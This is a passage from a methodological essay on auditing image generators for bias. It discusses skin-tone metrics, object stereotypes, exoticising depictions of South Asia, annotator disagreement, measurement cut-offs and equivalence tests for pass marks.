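| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Prompt asked for a Black/African American person | 45.9 |
| SDXL | Prompt asked for a Black/African American person | 32.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | Gemini labelled the person Black | 31.5 |
| Flux Schnell | Gemini labelled the person Black | 48.0 |
| Imagen 4 Fast | Gemini labelled the person Black | 50.1 |

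An audit that only counted Black people would miss the difference of nearly 19 points between Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Imagen.

The two studies interpret darker average skin tones differently. Wilson and colleagues see the drop in the average from 45.9 to 32.7 as a sign of increased stereotyping. Mucher and colleagues credit Stable Diffusion 3.5, whose average is even lower, with the most diverse skin tones of their three generators. Both readings are possible because an average doesn't show the spread. Stable Diffusion 3.5 produced more varied tones within each racial group than the other two generators, whereas SDXL's tones varied less than those of earlier versions. An auditor should report both the average and the spread.

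In Wilson and colleagues' results, average lightness for a person who is "working class or poor" fell from 52.9 to 38.1. This drop is slightly larger than the one for the Black identity, which contradicts their claim that darkening to this extent is unique to that identity. SDXL's average for a person with no stated identity was 58.3, so mentioning poverty made the skin about 20 points darker. This association is worrying, but it comes from a single prompt.

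The average hue angle across all the stigmatised identities also rose, from 41.7° in Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 51.6° in SDXL, so skin became less red. Wilson and colleagues consider this important because people with yellower skin report more discrimination.

In *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics*, Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2021) compared skin colour in photographs of 345 volunteers with readings from a colormeter, a device that measures skin under its own light. The photographs were taken with different cameras on different days, all under the same office lighting. Even so, the lightness of a person's face differed by 38 or 39 points on average between their lightest and darkest photographs. The average difference between Black and White volunteers was only 13 points.

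Using a single camera and correcting for a grey background raised the correlation between photographs and colormeter readings from 0.45 to 0.92. An auditor can reproduce part of this correction by asking for a plain grey background and subtracting its lightness from that of the face. Suppose one generator draws a face with a lightness of 42 against a background of 50, and another draws a face of 50 against a background of 58. Both faces are 8 points darker than their backgrounds, so the difference between them may be due to exposure. The correction is less reliable for generated pictures because the same light may not fall on the face and the background, and an auditor can't check the result with a colormeter because there is no skin to measure.

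Averaging many images removes random variation in lighting, but not a generator's tendency to make bright or gloomy pictures. Imagen also drew Hispanic and Asian people with lighter skin than the other two generators did, so brighter pictures may explain part of the difference for Black people. Wilson and colleagues tried to limit the problem by asking for daylight and a neutral background in every prompt. This makes their comparisons between prompts more convincing, provided the generator followed the instruction equally well each time.

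Wilson and colleagues used real photographs as a baseline for spread. The standard deviation of lightness was 8.2 points for SDXL and between 10.1 and 12.0 for three collections of real faces. Hue varied 36% more in SDXL's images than in one of the collections, but only about half as much as in the other two. Differences in cameras and lighting can widen the spread in real photographs, so SDXL's apparent uniformity may come partly from more consistent lighting and camera effects in its pictures.

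Skin measurements can show that one generator renders a group with darker, lighter or less varied skin than another does, but not that a particular average is wrong. Black people, for example, have no single correct skin lightness. A very light average for them may reflect a bias towards light skin, and a very dark one may reflect a stereotype that ignores the group's variety.

### What a group's name does to a car

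Stereotypes can also appear in pictures without people. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduced SODA (Stereotyped Object Diagnostic Audit), which tests whether naming a group in the prompt changes the generated object. For example, it might compare images from the base prompt "car, one product only, no people" with images from "car for women, one product only, no people".

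The current version covers five generators and eight objects: cars, laptops, backpacks, cups, teddy bears, sofas, clocks and toasters. Each object has one base prompt and nine that name a group by age, gender or ethnicity. Each generator produced 20 images per prompt, for a total of 8,000. GPT-4o, a vision-language model, labelled eight attributes in each image, such as a car's colour and body type. A team member who had not worked on the labelling checked a sample of 1,040 labels and agreed with 92.3% of them.

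SODA has three metrics, each averaged over the attributes:

- Base vs. Demographic Divergence Score (BDS) = Jensen–Shannon divergence between the base prompt's results and one group's results
- Cross-Demographic Disparity Score (CDS) = average Jensen–Shannon divergence between pairs of groups, such as men and women
- Visual Attribute Concentration Score (VAC) = 1 − (entropy of the results ÷ maximum possible entropy)

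Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0 when two sets of shares are identical. Entropy measures variety, so VAC is 1 if all 20 cars are black and 0 if every possible colour is equally common. BDS measures how much naming a group changes the object, CDS measures how much the groups differ from each other, and VAC measures how uniform the results are for one prompt.

Naming a group in the prompt often clearly changed the images. GPT Image-1 drew only sedans for the base prompt, but only hatchbacks when the prompt added "for young adults". Its toasters were all silver for the base prompt, but 90% were light pink "for women". Average BDS was highest for elderly people (0.302) and women (0.295), and lowest for middle-aged people (0.222) and White people (0.234).

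With only 20 images per prompt, chance inflates these scores, as it does total variation distance. Choi and colleagues shuffled the images between the base prompt and the group prompt 10,000 times to see how large a BDS chance could produce. The observed score was significant at the 1% level in 269 of 360 combinations of generator, object and group. SDXL's scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.36, but only 18 of 72 were significant, compared with 70 of 72 for GPT Image-1. A BDS of 0.2 may therefore reflect little more than chance when a generator's output is varied.

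Choi and colleagues conclude from the low scores for White and middle-aged people that generators design for these users by default when given a "neutral" prompt. For White people, the evidence is weaker than the low scores suggest, because naming them significantly changed the object in 31 of 40 combinations, more often than naming men (28) or Asian people (27). A low score could also mean that a phrase such as "for middle-aged people" gives the generator little information about how the object should look.

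The paper reports 852 cases in which all 20 images shared an attribute, and calls this 26.6% of the combinations of generator, object and group, but there are only 360 such combinations. The percentage fits a total of 3,200 cases (5 generators × 8 objects × 10 prompts × 8 attributes). That total includes the base prompts, so some of the 852 must be defaults with no link to a group, such as GPT Image-1's sedans. A more useful count is the 109 cases in which one value dominated the base images and naming a group replaced it with another.

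Some of those changes may not come from bias. Qwen Image drew white cars when the prompt said "for White people" and black backpacks when it said "for Black people", perhaps because it treated the group's name as a colour. Repeating the test with "European" and "African American" would help check this. Imagen and Flux drew menstrual cups for the prompt "cup for women". Choi and colleagues call this the most extreme bias they found, but a menstrual cup is a real product that fits those words.

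SODA can show that naming a group changes an object under a particular prompt, but not that the change is unwelcome, because adding "for elderly people" implies that the design should be adapted. Some buyers will appreciate a laptop with large keys and others will find it patronising. Auditors also can't learn much from the results about users who never mention a group. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) tested the opposite direction in *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, using 3,217 gender-neutral prompts about activities, objects and settings to see which gender appeared. A generator that makes cars pink for women won't necessarily draw women when a prompt mentions a pink car, so auditors have to test each direction separately.

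Fixing one of these patterns can make another worse. When Choi and colleagues added "avoiding stereotypical styles" to the prompts with the largest disparities, differences between groups (CDS) fell by 31% on average. Flux also produced slightly more varied objects within each group. GPT Image-1 instead reduced the difference between men's and women's cars by drawing almost the same car for everyone, and its concentration score rose by 9.9%. In an audit that measured only differences between groups, both models would have appeared to improve.

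## Judging stereotypes and demeaning images

A picture of people can please one viewer and offend another. For the prompt "People spending their day in Peshawar", image generators produced pictures of dusty streets and signs of poverty. Peshawar has dusty streets, so the pictures match the prompt, but a Pakistani viewer objected because the city also has markets, old frescoes and woodwork, and because the media already tend to show South Asia as poor.

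The same picture might offend nobody in a news report about road repairs. An image can stereotype a group, demean it, erase it or exoticise it (make it look strange and spectacular). In each case, the harm lies in what the image means to people in a particular setting, so the harm has no error rate. An auditor can still estimate how often such images appear, but first has to find out what people object to and why.

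### What people from South Asia objected to

Qadri, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *AI's Regimes of Representation*, collected this and other objections from 36 people with close knowledge of Pakistan, India or Bangladesh. Seventeen were academics, nine worked in museums, the arts or similar fields, and ten drew on personal experience. Each attended two 90-minute focus groups with people who knew the same country. In the first, they discussed good and bad depictions in the media. They then suggested prompts, which the researchers used to compile a list of 120. The researchers ran each prompt on two of four generators and kept two images from each. In the second session, each participant reviewed the images from four or five prompts.

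Some participants complained about plain mistakes. The prompt "Heer Ranjha", the title of a love story from rural Punjab, produced an image of a man who looked like a north Indian monarch, with no woman. Participants expected accuracy only where a subject has a recognised appearance, such as a landmark or a historical figure. An auditor can count these failures as adherence errors.

Participants also noticed that the images often showed one culture in place of its neighbours. Pakistani and Bangladeshi participants thought that the "South Asian family" wore Indian clothes, and the images for "Bangladeshi Language Day" contained Hindi text. An Indian participant pointed out that images of "Indian cultural dancers" showed mainly upper-caste dances.

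Other images repeated clichés. Pictures of the daily life of Dalits, who are at the bottom of India's caste hierarchy, showed dirt and hardship but none of their songs or celebrations. Participants discussing exoticising mentioned snake charmers, cows in the street, women in heavy silver jewellery, and colours that were either sepia or far too bright. They knew these from films and postcards, and some recognised the colours in the generated images.

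Four images per prompt are too few to show how often a generator does any of this. The participants all spoke English and probably came mostly from upper-class, urban backgrounds, and the generators are now old. The study is good evidence of what an audit should look for, but weak evidence of how common those problems are in current products. *Back to the Communities* also developed its method with formal and informal cultural experts, and presents it as a way to inform debate, not as a comprehensive test.

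### Naming the harms

To count these harms, an auditor needs definitions that separate them. Corvi and colleagues base theirs on speech act theory, which studies what people do by saying something. Someone who asks "Can you pass the salt?" says certain words, makes a request, and may get someone to pass the salt. By analogy, stereotyping, demeaning and erasing are things a system's output does, distinct from the harm that results.

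| Type | What the output does, in Corvi and colleagues' taxonomy | Example from Qadri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyping | Presents a group's members as alike and unlike others, and treats the shared trait as a mark of belonging | Men at a protest in Pakistan all wear traditional dress, and most wear prayer caps |
| Demeaning | Lowers a group's standing by stigmatising it, setting it apart, reducing it to one feature or dehumanising it | Villages of Adivasis, India's indigenous peoples, look dirty |
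| Erasing | Ignores differences that matter socially, or a group's existence | A Dalit family celebrates Diwali in the upper-caste way |

Under these definitions, a stereotype can be positive, neutral or negative, and praise can be demeaning if it reduces people to a single admirable trait. The taxonomy has no separate category for exoticising pictures, but they fit best under demeaning, even if they are beautiful, because they set a group apart and reduce it to something colourful.

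The taxonomy is about language, so it needs some adaptation for pictures. A writer can claim in one sentence that all members of a group share a trait, but a picture of one man in a prayer cap shows only that man. The stereotype appears when nearly every picture shows the same thing, so an auditor has to judge stereotyping and erasure mostly from sets of images. A single picture can still be demeaning, for example if it shows a person as an animal.

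### From a complaint to a percentage

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a procedure that political scientists use to measure disputed ideas such as democracy. The researcher starts with the background concept, which is everything people might mean by a term, and narrows it to an explicit definition. The researcher then turns the definition into an instrument, such as a set of questions for annotators, and applies it to get measurements.

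Wallach and colleagues complain that AI researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. If annotators see only the question "Is this image stereotypical?", each has to supply their own definition of "stereotypical". Some will say no to an image of a white woman volunteering in Africa because such women exist, and others will say yes because the scene is so familiar. The resulting percentage combines judgments based on different definitions.

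Here is how an auditor might measure images that exoticise a group:

1. **Background concept:** the complaints about snake charmers, silver jewellery, odd colours and pictures that resemble tourists' photographs.
2. **Definition:** an image exoticises a group if details that the prompt didn't request make the group's everyday life look strange or spectacular.
3. **Instrument:** annotators answer "yes", "no" or "can't tell" to four questions. Is everyone in traditional dress, although people there often wear other clothes for this activity? Are all signs of modern life missing from a place that would have them? Do animals, performers or ornaments dominate an ordinary scene? Are the colours sepia or unnaturally bright? The image counts as exoticising if at least two answers are "yes".
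4. **Measurement:** the share of images that meet this rule.

The question about clothes requires local knowledge, so the choice of annotators is part of the measurement method. The auditor must also say which images the percentage describes. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement* (Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, 2024) recommends defining what is measured as the amount of a concept in instances from a population. Here, that is the share (amount) of exoticising pictures (concept) among images (instances) that a generator returns for everyday requests about South Asian cities (population).

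Suppose the auditor writes 100 everyday prompts, generates 10 images for each, and has five people who have lived in the region annotate every image. If at least three of the five judge that an image meets the rule for 180 of the 1,000 images, the estimated prevalence is 18%. If images from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, as in the earlier examples, the 1,000 images give about as much precision as 270 independent ones, and the margin of error is 4.6 percentage points.

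The auditor should then run the same prompts with European cities and use annotators who know those cities. If 4% of those images meet the rule, the generator treats the two regions differently. If 18% do, it may exoticise every place it draws.

### Testing what the percentage means

An estimate of 18% is useful only if the instrument measures exoticising and not something else. This property is called construct validity. Wallach and colleagues describe seven kinds of evidence for it, four of which are especially useful here.

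**Content validity** means that the definition and questions cover the important parts of the concept and nothing outside it. To check this, the auditor can show the definition and questions to people from the region before annotation starts. These reviewers might say that leaving out the question about colour misses something several of Qadri and colleagues' participants noticed. They might also object to a question about dirt, because showing a place as poor is different from showing it as exotic.

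**Convergent validity** means the results agree with those of another sound measure of the same concept. For example, the auditor could show other people from the region two images at a time and ask which looks more like a tourist's idea of the place. They should usually choose the images that meet the rule.

Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, show what can go wrong without this check. They used software and human raters to compare the attractiveness of generated faces with that of photographed people. Between versions 6 and 8 of the image generator Midjourney, the gap shrank from 0.88 to 0.36 standard deviations in the software's scores but grew from 0.97 to 1.62 points in people's ratings on a seven-point scale. An auditor with only the software would have reported an improvement that people didn't see. The software had passed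 an easier test, in which it scored faces higher when the prompt asked for attractive people than when it asked for unattractive ones.

**Discriminant validity** means that the results differ from measurements of other concepts. Weddings are a good test because fine clothes and bright colours are normal at them. If the instrument flags most wedding pictures, it is detecting festive clothes and colours. The auditor can also have people rate the same images for poverty. Some overlap is likely, but if the two sets of results are almost identical, the instrument may be measuring poverty.

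**Consequential validity** concerns what happens when people act on the measurement. A developer could reduce the 18% by dressing everyone in jeans, which would replace exoticising with erasure. Qadri and colleagues' participants objected to headscarves appearing in every picture of Muslim women, but not to headscarves in pictures of Eid. The auditor should therefore measure erasure too, and repeat both measurements after any fix.

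### When software looks for demeaning content

Annotators are expensive, so an auditor may want to have software answer the questions instead. Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning*, attempted this for software that writes a one-sentence description of a picture. They devised several measures for each of five kinds of harm and tested them on captions for two large image collections.

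For one measure, the team used published word lists to find demeaning words. Many words have several meanings, so the team calculated a range. The lower bound included a word only if all its meanings were on a list, and the upper bound included it if any meaning was. For one collection, the best estimate was 28 captions out of 14,560, with bounds of 7 and 613. Even if the lists were perfect, the true share could be anywhere from 0.05% to 4.2%.

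Another measure looked for captions that wrongly included a word, since a stereotype might explain the mistake. It flagged 65% of captions for one collection and 79% for the other. Wang and colleagues warn that these figures are far too high. For example, the dictionary they used treats a street as a kind of road, so a caption that said "street" could be flagged as too specific. In a search for captions that failed to mention people, the software mistook the word "pop" for a reference to a father.

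The team concludes that "numbers never tell the full story" and that measures should be revised repeatedly, ideally with the people the system could harm. An automated search for exoticising images would have similar problems, because a sari or an elephant is exotic in some pictures and ordinary in others.

Image auditors can copy the practice of publishing bounds. In the example, 60 images might meet the rule according to all five annotators, and 410 according to at least one. The auditor would then report 18%, with a range from 6% to 41%.

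### Reporting disagreement by group

When people disagree about whether two photographs in a biometric test show the same person, the disagreement is error, because records show who is right. There may be no correct answer to whether an image is demeaning, and disagreement about it can be the main result.

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, studied this with 637 raters and 1,000 pairs of a prompt and a generated image. They recruited similar numbers of raters for each of 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity. Raters scored how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought others would find it. They often disagreed, with a reliability of 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The team chose images that had divided earlier raters, so agreement about ordinary images would probably be higher.

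Some of the disagreement was related to raters' race and gender. When one Black and one White rater scored an image's harm to themselves, the probability that the Black rater gave the higher score was 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. For women compared with men, it was 0.55. When raters scored harm to others, these figures fell to 0.53 and 0.52. Auditors who ask raters only whether "people" would find an image harmful may therefore miss part of the difference between groups.

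*Just a strange pic* (2025) found that annotators agreed less about harm to themselves than about harm to others. It also repeated its comparisons without images depicting the annotators' own identities, to test whether those images explained the differences. An audit of exoticising images could include the same check.

Most of the disagreement was between individuals, though. Among combinations of age and ethnicity, Black raters aged 18 to 27 were the most cohesive, agreeing with each other 1.39 times as much as with everyone else. If their agreement with others was 0.22, their agreement with each other was only about 0.31. With agreement that low, one or even three Black annotators can't represent the views of Black people in general.

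Rastogi and colleagues also simulated small panels, because companies often use only three to five raters per image. Of the 450 images in the bias category, panels of Black, Latino or South Asian raters each flagged 24 to 28 (about 6%) that panels of everyone else passed as safe. Some of these disagreements may be due to chance, because each image had only about six raters from each ethnic group. The simulation drew five answers at a time from those same few people, so running it 100 times couldn't show how new raters would answer.

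The usual safety checks did worst on bias. Raters trained in a company-style safety policy and two automated classifiers all passed 307 of the 450 bias images, and they agreed that only 16 were unsafe. The diverse raters often disagreed with those passes. The paper calls such cases false negatives, but "disagreements" is a safer term because "false negatives" treats the diverse raters' most common score as ground truth. That score also used the higher of each person's two harm ratings, which makes an image more likely to count as harmful.

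*Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) found that diverse raters were stricter than experts about bias, but it also found some violent images that experts called unsafe and diverse raters called safe.

An auditor should therefore publish each annotator group's results and size. Suppose a second panel, with no ties to South Asia, judges 6% of the images exoticising, compared with the first panel's 18%. The average is 12% if the panels have equal weight, but 8.4% if they are weighted to match a pool with four outsiders for every insider. The images are the same in both cases, so a single average mostly reflects whom the auditor recruited.

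Prompting a language model to rate images in place of missing annotators works poorly. Rastogi and colleagues told a small open model to rate images as a member of each group would. The correlation between its ratings and that group's real ratings averaged 0.23, up from 0.02 without the instruction. A larger model might do better, but an auditor would need real annotators to check this.

### Whether the pictures change what people think

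Annotators can tell an auditor what an image conveys to them, but not whether it changes anyone's beliefs or behaviour. Testing that requires randomly assigning people to see different images in an experiment.

AlDahoul and colleagues' test of beliefs about beards was one of four such experiments. The others asked Americans to estimate the share of White people in certain professions, the share of men in others, and the share of Middle Eastern women who wear head coverings. Some participants first described six generated pictures, while others saw none. Those who saw only stereotypical pictures gave more stereotyped estimates than those who saw none in every experiment except the one on the share of White people in a profession. Varied pictures made estimates less stereotyped in all four. Telling participants that the pictures came from AI rather than an artist made no significant difference,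 but the researchers had planned for effects of about half a standard deviation, so they could have missed a smaller one.

These experiments show that pictures can change an estimate but may not make it more accurate. In the experiment on race and professions, only one of the six varied pictures showed a White person, so someone who moved their estimate towards one in six could end up further from the real workforce figure. Describing each person's beard or head covering also drew attention to the feature the final question was about.

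Alvero and colleagues tested a decision with more at stake by asking 570 American adults to assess applicants for a customer service job. Some of the applications came with ordinary photographs, retouched photographs or AI-generated faces, depending on the participant's group. Every group also assessed the same 12 candidates with real photographs, mixed in with the others, to test whether seeing the AI faces changed how people judged those 12.

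| Judgement of the same 12 candidates | Effect of AI faces compared with ordinary photographs | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Hireability rating | 0.15 points lower | 0.042 |
| Trustworthiness rating | 0.17 points lower | 0.007 |
| Invited to interview | 72.5% instead of 77.4% | 0.037 |

The ratings fell by about 3% of their average, and roughly one candidate in 20 lost an interview. Retouched photographs had no such effect. The paper corrects for testing three outcomes and finds all three significant in one-sided tests that the team specified in advance. With the same correction and two-sided tests, only the fall in trustworthiness would be significant at the 5% level, so the loss of interviews needs confirmation.

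The experiment also doesn't show what ordinary generated images do. The team picked eight AI faces that people had rated as very attractive, averaging 5.75 out of 7, while the real faces averaged 2.99. The retouching made faces only slightly more attractive. The effect could therefore come from beauty, the polished look of AI images, or the mix of people shown. Alvero and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and also acknowledge that they tested one job in a single session.

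An auditor who finds that 18% of a generator's images are stereotyped shouldn't claim from that figure alone that the images change viewers' beliefs. To test whether they do, the auditor could randomly assign people to see either the generator's images of South Asian cities or a more varied set, and a week later ask them about the region.

### Why existing instruments go unused

Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, interviewed 12 people whose jobs involved testing systems built on language models. All had run into problems that kept them from using public instruments, and no more than one or two of them used any given instrument.

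Many of the problems were failures of validity. One participant had tried a dataset that was supposed to measure gender bias in hate speech detectors, and found that many of its examples merely contained words about gender. Others found mislabelled examples, or stereotypes that had nothing to do with their product. Even with a sound instrument, participants sometimes could not tell when a score was bad enough to matter. Licences, data security and lack of time also made measurement harder, and some participants put off measuring harms that they did not know how to fix.

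The sample is small and probably skewed. The researchers emailed 73 strangers and got one interview, and people with complaints may have been more willing to talk. The interviews show which problems exist but not how common they are.

Harvey and colleagues recommend that designers publish their definitions, make instruments easy to modify, and report typical scores for known cases. For exoticising images, designers would publish how often several well-known generators produce them, so that a company can see whether a rate of 18% is unusually high. Someone who adapts the questions for pictures of West Africa would have to test their validity again with people from the region.

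### The charge of subjectivity

The auditor chose the definition, the questions, the annotators and the rule of two "yes" answers, and different choices would have given a different percentage. The 18% is therefore weaker evidence than a false match rate, which another laboratory can check against identity records.

Wallach and colleagues answer that the choices exist anyway, and that writing them down lets other people dispute them. A community group can read a definition and say what is missing from it, even if the group can't read a classifier's code. Another auditor can give the same questions to new annotators from the same groups and check whether they get a similar percentage.

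Repetition shows only whether the result is stable. If the questions are narrow enough, annotators may agree almost perfectly on something that the people depicted don't regard as harmful. So the auditor should ask people from the depicted group about the definition before starting and again after seeing the results.

Publishing every annotator's answers also lets readers settle part of an argument by recounting. Someone who thinks traditional dress should never count as exoticising can remove that question and apply the rule to the other three. If the prevalence falls only from 18% to 16%, the objection hardly matters, but a fall to 5% would mean that most of the finding depended on a judgement about clothes.

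## Testing how far the verdict depends on cut-offs and pass marks

The rule that an image exoticises a group if it gets at least two "yes" answers is a cut-off, and most generator audits contain several more. A measurement cut-off determines what the auditor counts, such as which faces are clear enough to label, while a pass mark determines whether the resulting figure is acceptable. Readers can see a pass mark and argue with it, but a measurement cut-off may be a software setting that nobody reports.

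### Faces the detector leaves out

A face detector gives each face it finds a confidence score. When Mucher and colleagues measured how alike generated faces were, they kept only faces that scored above 0.85. The main paper doesn't report how many faces this removed from each group. If a generator draws equal numbers of Black and White people, and 75% of the Black faces and 90% of the White ones pass the threshold, Black people will make up about 45% of the remaining faces. If the removed Black faces are mostly dim or turned away, those that remain will also look more alike than the full set of Black faces did.

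Geradts reports that one face recognition system failed on 22% of the test images when its minimum distance between the eyes was left at the default. Lowering the minimum reduced this to 3.3%. Most of the images it failed on only at the default were small faces in security camera stills and video. False match rates differed greatly between groups on these kinds of image but negligibly on passport photos, so keeping the default would have hidden much of the difference between groups.

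Detectors can also exclude a whole style of picture. Wei and colleagues note that their analysis left out cartoon-like images because the detector found no faces in them. Naik and Nushi (2023) dropped entire occupations for a similar reason in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, their audit of DALL-E 2 and the first version of Stable Diffusion. Photographers, for example, tended to have a camera in front of their faces.

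### Labels forced into one category

Mucher and colleagues told Gemini to put each person into "EXACTLY ONE category". This is a cut-off too, because the likeliest label is used however small its lead. Suppose a tool gives each of 100 faces a 55% chance of looking White to an observer and a 45% chance of looking Latino. Forcing a choice counts all 100 people as White. Adding up the probabilities gives 55 White and 45 Latino people, and requiring 80% confidence leaves nobody classified. If a tool returns only a category name, the auditor can ask for a second choice to find out how many faces were close calls.

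Human votes have the same weakness. Naik and Nushi had three people label each image, accepted any label that two of them chose, and excluded the image if all three disagreed. Suppose annotators call a White face White 90% of the time and split the rest equally between two other groups. For a Latino face, they choose Latino 40% of the time, White 30% and Middle Eastern 30%. The rule would then exclude about 1% of the White faces and 22% of the Latino ones.

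### Similarity scores and safety filters

*Not Safe for All* (2026) tests whether safety filters treat harmless prompts worse when the user writes in a non-standard dialect of English. It uses CLIP to measure how closely the images made with and without the filter match a standard-English version of the prompt. If the filter lowers the similarity by more than 0.1, the image counts as over-censored. The study reports that its results hold at other cut-offs.

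Using a fixed drop in score as the cut-off can still be unfair to a group whose images start with lower scores. Suppose the filter replaces a picture with an unrelated one that scores 0.12. If the original picture for a standard-English prompt scored 0.30, the score falls by 0.18 and the prompt counts as censored. If the generator understands a dialect less well, its picture for a dialect prompt may have scored only 0.21. The same replacement then lowers the score by 0.09, which doesn't count as censorship. Publishing the starting scores for each dialect would reveal this problem.

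The filter's setting determines which images reach the auditor. *CuRe* (2025), a benchmark of cultural subjects, got images for 94.8% of its architecture requests to DALL-E 3 but only 33.5% of its requests for people. Stable Diffusion 1.5 returned images for 98.8% of the requests for people. Suppose an image model draws equal numbers of women and men, and its filter blocks 60% of the pictures of women and 20% of those of men. Only 33% of the pictures the auditor receives will show women, and the auditor may blame the image model for the imbalance.

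A stricter setting may reduce one kind of error but increase the other. *OVERT* found that models that rejected more harmful requests also tended to reject more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898. A filter can also protect one group less than another. *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models* (2025) found some evidence that Meta's generator refused sexualised requests about Black girls less often than the same requests about White and Asian girls. Where a product lets users change the filter, the auditor should repeat the test at each setting and report both kinds of error for each group.

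### One scale, several gaps

Seo and colleagues' count of ignored edits excluded those that scored 3 out of 5 for success, a score meaning that the editor had applied some of the request but missed key elements. Counting those edits as failures raises the rate from 6.2% to 8.0% for FLUX.2-dev, from 21.6% to 25.8% for Step1X-Edit, and from 3.0% to 6.1% for Qwen-Edit. Qwen-Edit's rate therefore rises from about half of FLUX.2-dev's to about three quarters of it.

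The cut-off can change a gap between groups even more. In this invented example, raters score how much an edit changed a person's apparent race, from 1 (same) to 5 (completely changed), with 3 meaning ambiguous.

| Lowest score that counts as a change | Group A | Group B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 22% | 18 |
| 3 | 30% | 14% | 16 |
| 4 | 10% | 12% | −2 |
| 5 | 3% | 5% | −2 |

With a cut at 3, the editor changes Group A's race more than twice as often as Group B's. With a cut at 4, Group B does slightly worse. The result changes because a fifth of Group A's edits received the ambiguous score of 3, compared with 2% of Group B's.

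Biometric testers handle this by varying the threshold, as the National Physical Laboratory did when it published error rates at five settings. An auditor who has saved the raw scores can do the same without generating new images, by recalculating each group's result at every threshold and plotting the curves. For a face detector, the plot should also show how many faces remain at each threshold. Rastogi and colleagues similarly plotted disagreement and sensitivity in harm ratings at different thresholds for each ethnic group of raters.

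The auditor still has to choose the main cut-off before seeing the results. For its significance tests, the National Physical Laboratory looked for thresholds within the normal operating range at which the variation was large enough to matter in practice, which requires looking at the results first. That is reasonable when searching for problems, but for a verdict the auditor should base the cut-off on how people will use the product.

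### From a target to a pass mark

Smith and colleagues distinguish audits that name a target ("target fairness") from those that also state a decision rule ("threshold fairness"). "Threshold" here means a pass mark, not a measurement cut-off. Auditors with only a target might report that a generator is 12 points from equal shares. To test threshold fairness, they would also state how many points are acceptable and, ideally, allow for uncertainty.

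They found that few audits state such a rule, and name only two clear examples. They think a target is enough for exploratory work, but anyone who claims that a generator is fair or ready for approval also needs a rule. Without one, a developer can claim to have achieved fairness after any reduction in a gap.

The distinction is hard to apply even for Smith and colleagues, who list Naik and Nushi's audit under both headings. The audit found that the share of women in DALL-E 2's images was within 5 percentage points of US workforce figures for only 8 of 43 occupations, and in Stable Diffusion's images for only 7. Naik and Nushi don't say how many would have been enough. They also report a correlation of 0.84 between DALL-E 2's shares of women and the workforce's. A vendor and a critic could therefore support opposite verdicts on DALL-E 2 by accurately quoting different results from the same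 audit.

Fifty images per occupation are also too few to determine reliably which occupations belong in the band. If an occupation is 50% women and a generator matches that share exactly, a sample of 50 would fall within 5 points of it only about 52% of the time. If the generator's true share were 60%, the sample would still fall within that range 22% of the time. But a generator that matched all 43 occupations would average at least 22 in the band, so small samples can't explain a count of 8.

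*INFELM* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a test of nine generators by researchers at TikTok, does set a pass mark. Each group's share must be within 20% of its expected share. If the target is equal shares, this allows 40% to 60% for each of two genders and 16% to 24% for each of five skin-tone groups. The pass mark is adapted from the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law that compares one group's rate with another's. It is looser than the original for gender, because it allows 40% women and 60% men, a ratio of 0.67, while the four-fifths rule requires at least 0.8.

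Jin and colleagues also apply the 20% limit to an overall score that runs from 0 (equal shares) to 1 (only one group). Suppose a generator shows dark-skinned people in 5% of images and each of the other four groups in 23.75%. It scores 0.19 and passes, although dark-skinned people appear only a quarter as often as the target requires. The two versions of the rule give different verdicts on this generator, but the same verdict on each of the nine that the team tested. The lowest score among those nine, for either gender or skin tone, was 0.36, which is above the 0.2 limit.

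This pass mark also depends on a measurement cut-off. In one validation, the team counted a skin-tone label as correct if it was within one step on the ten-step Monk scale. Because each of the five groups covers two steps, a "correct" label can put a face in the wrong group.

### Testing a tolerance band

A tolerance band should reflect the smallest difference that matters to the people using the images. For a publisher choosing 20 pictures of scientists for a textbook, a difference of 5 percentage points is one person. An auditor might therefore set a target in advance of 50% women, plus or minus 5 points, and then find 46% in 400 independent images.

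An ordinary significance test against 50% gives a p-value of 0.11. A non-significant difference like this would count as equitable under one of the National Physical Laboratory's criteria. But the result is also compatible with a true share of 43%, which is outside the band, so the test doesn't show that the difference is small.

Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, recommend an equivalence test for audits of insurance prices. It starts by assuming that the gap is too large and asks whether the data rule that out. The usual version runs two one-sided tests, one for each edge of the band. Here the standard error is √(46 × 54 ÷ 400), or about 2.5 points:

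- Is the share above 45%? (46 − 45) ÷ 2.5 = 0.4, which gives a p-value of 0.34.
- Is the share below 55%? (55 − 46) ÷ 2.5 = 3.6, which gives a p-value below 0.001.

Both p-values must be below 0.05, and the first is not. An equivalent check is whether the 90% confidence interval fits inside the band:

46 ± 1.645 × 2.5 = 41.9 to 50.1

The interval extends below 45% but is partly inside the band, so the generator neither passes nor fails. Huang and Hooker call this third verdict "insufficient information", and an auditor who reaches it needs to collect more data.

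| Women | Images | p-value against 50% | 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 1.00 | 45.9% to 54.1% | Pass |
| 46% | 400 | 0.11 | 41.9% to 50.1% | Insufficient information |
| 43% | 400 | 0.005 | 38.9% to 47.1% | Insufficient information |
| 40% | 400 | below 0.001 | 36.0% to 44.0% | Fail |
| 48% | 5,000 | 0.005 | 46.8% to 49.2% | Pass |

The third and fifth rows have the same p-value but different verdicts. With 5,000 images, the auditor can be confident that the share is below 50% and that the shortfall is tolerable.

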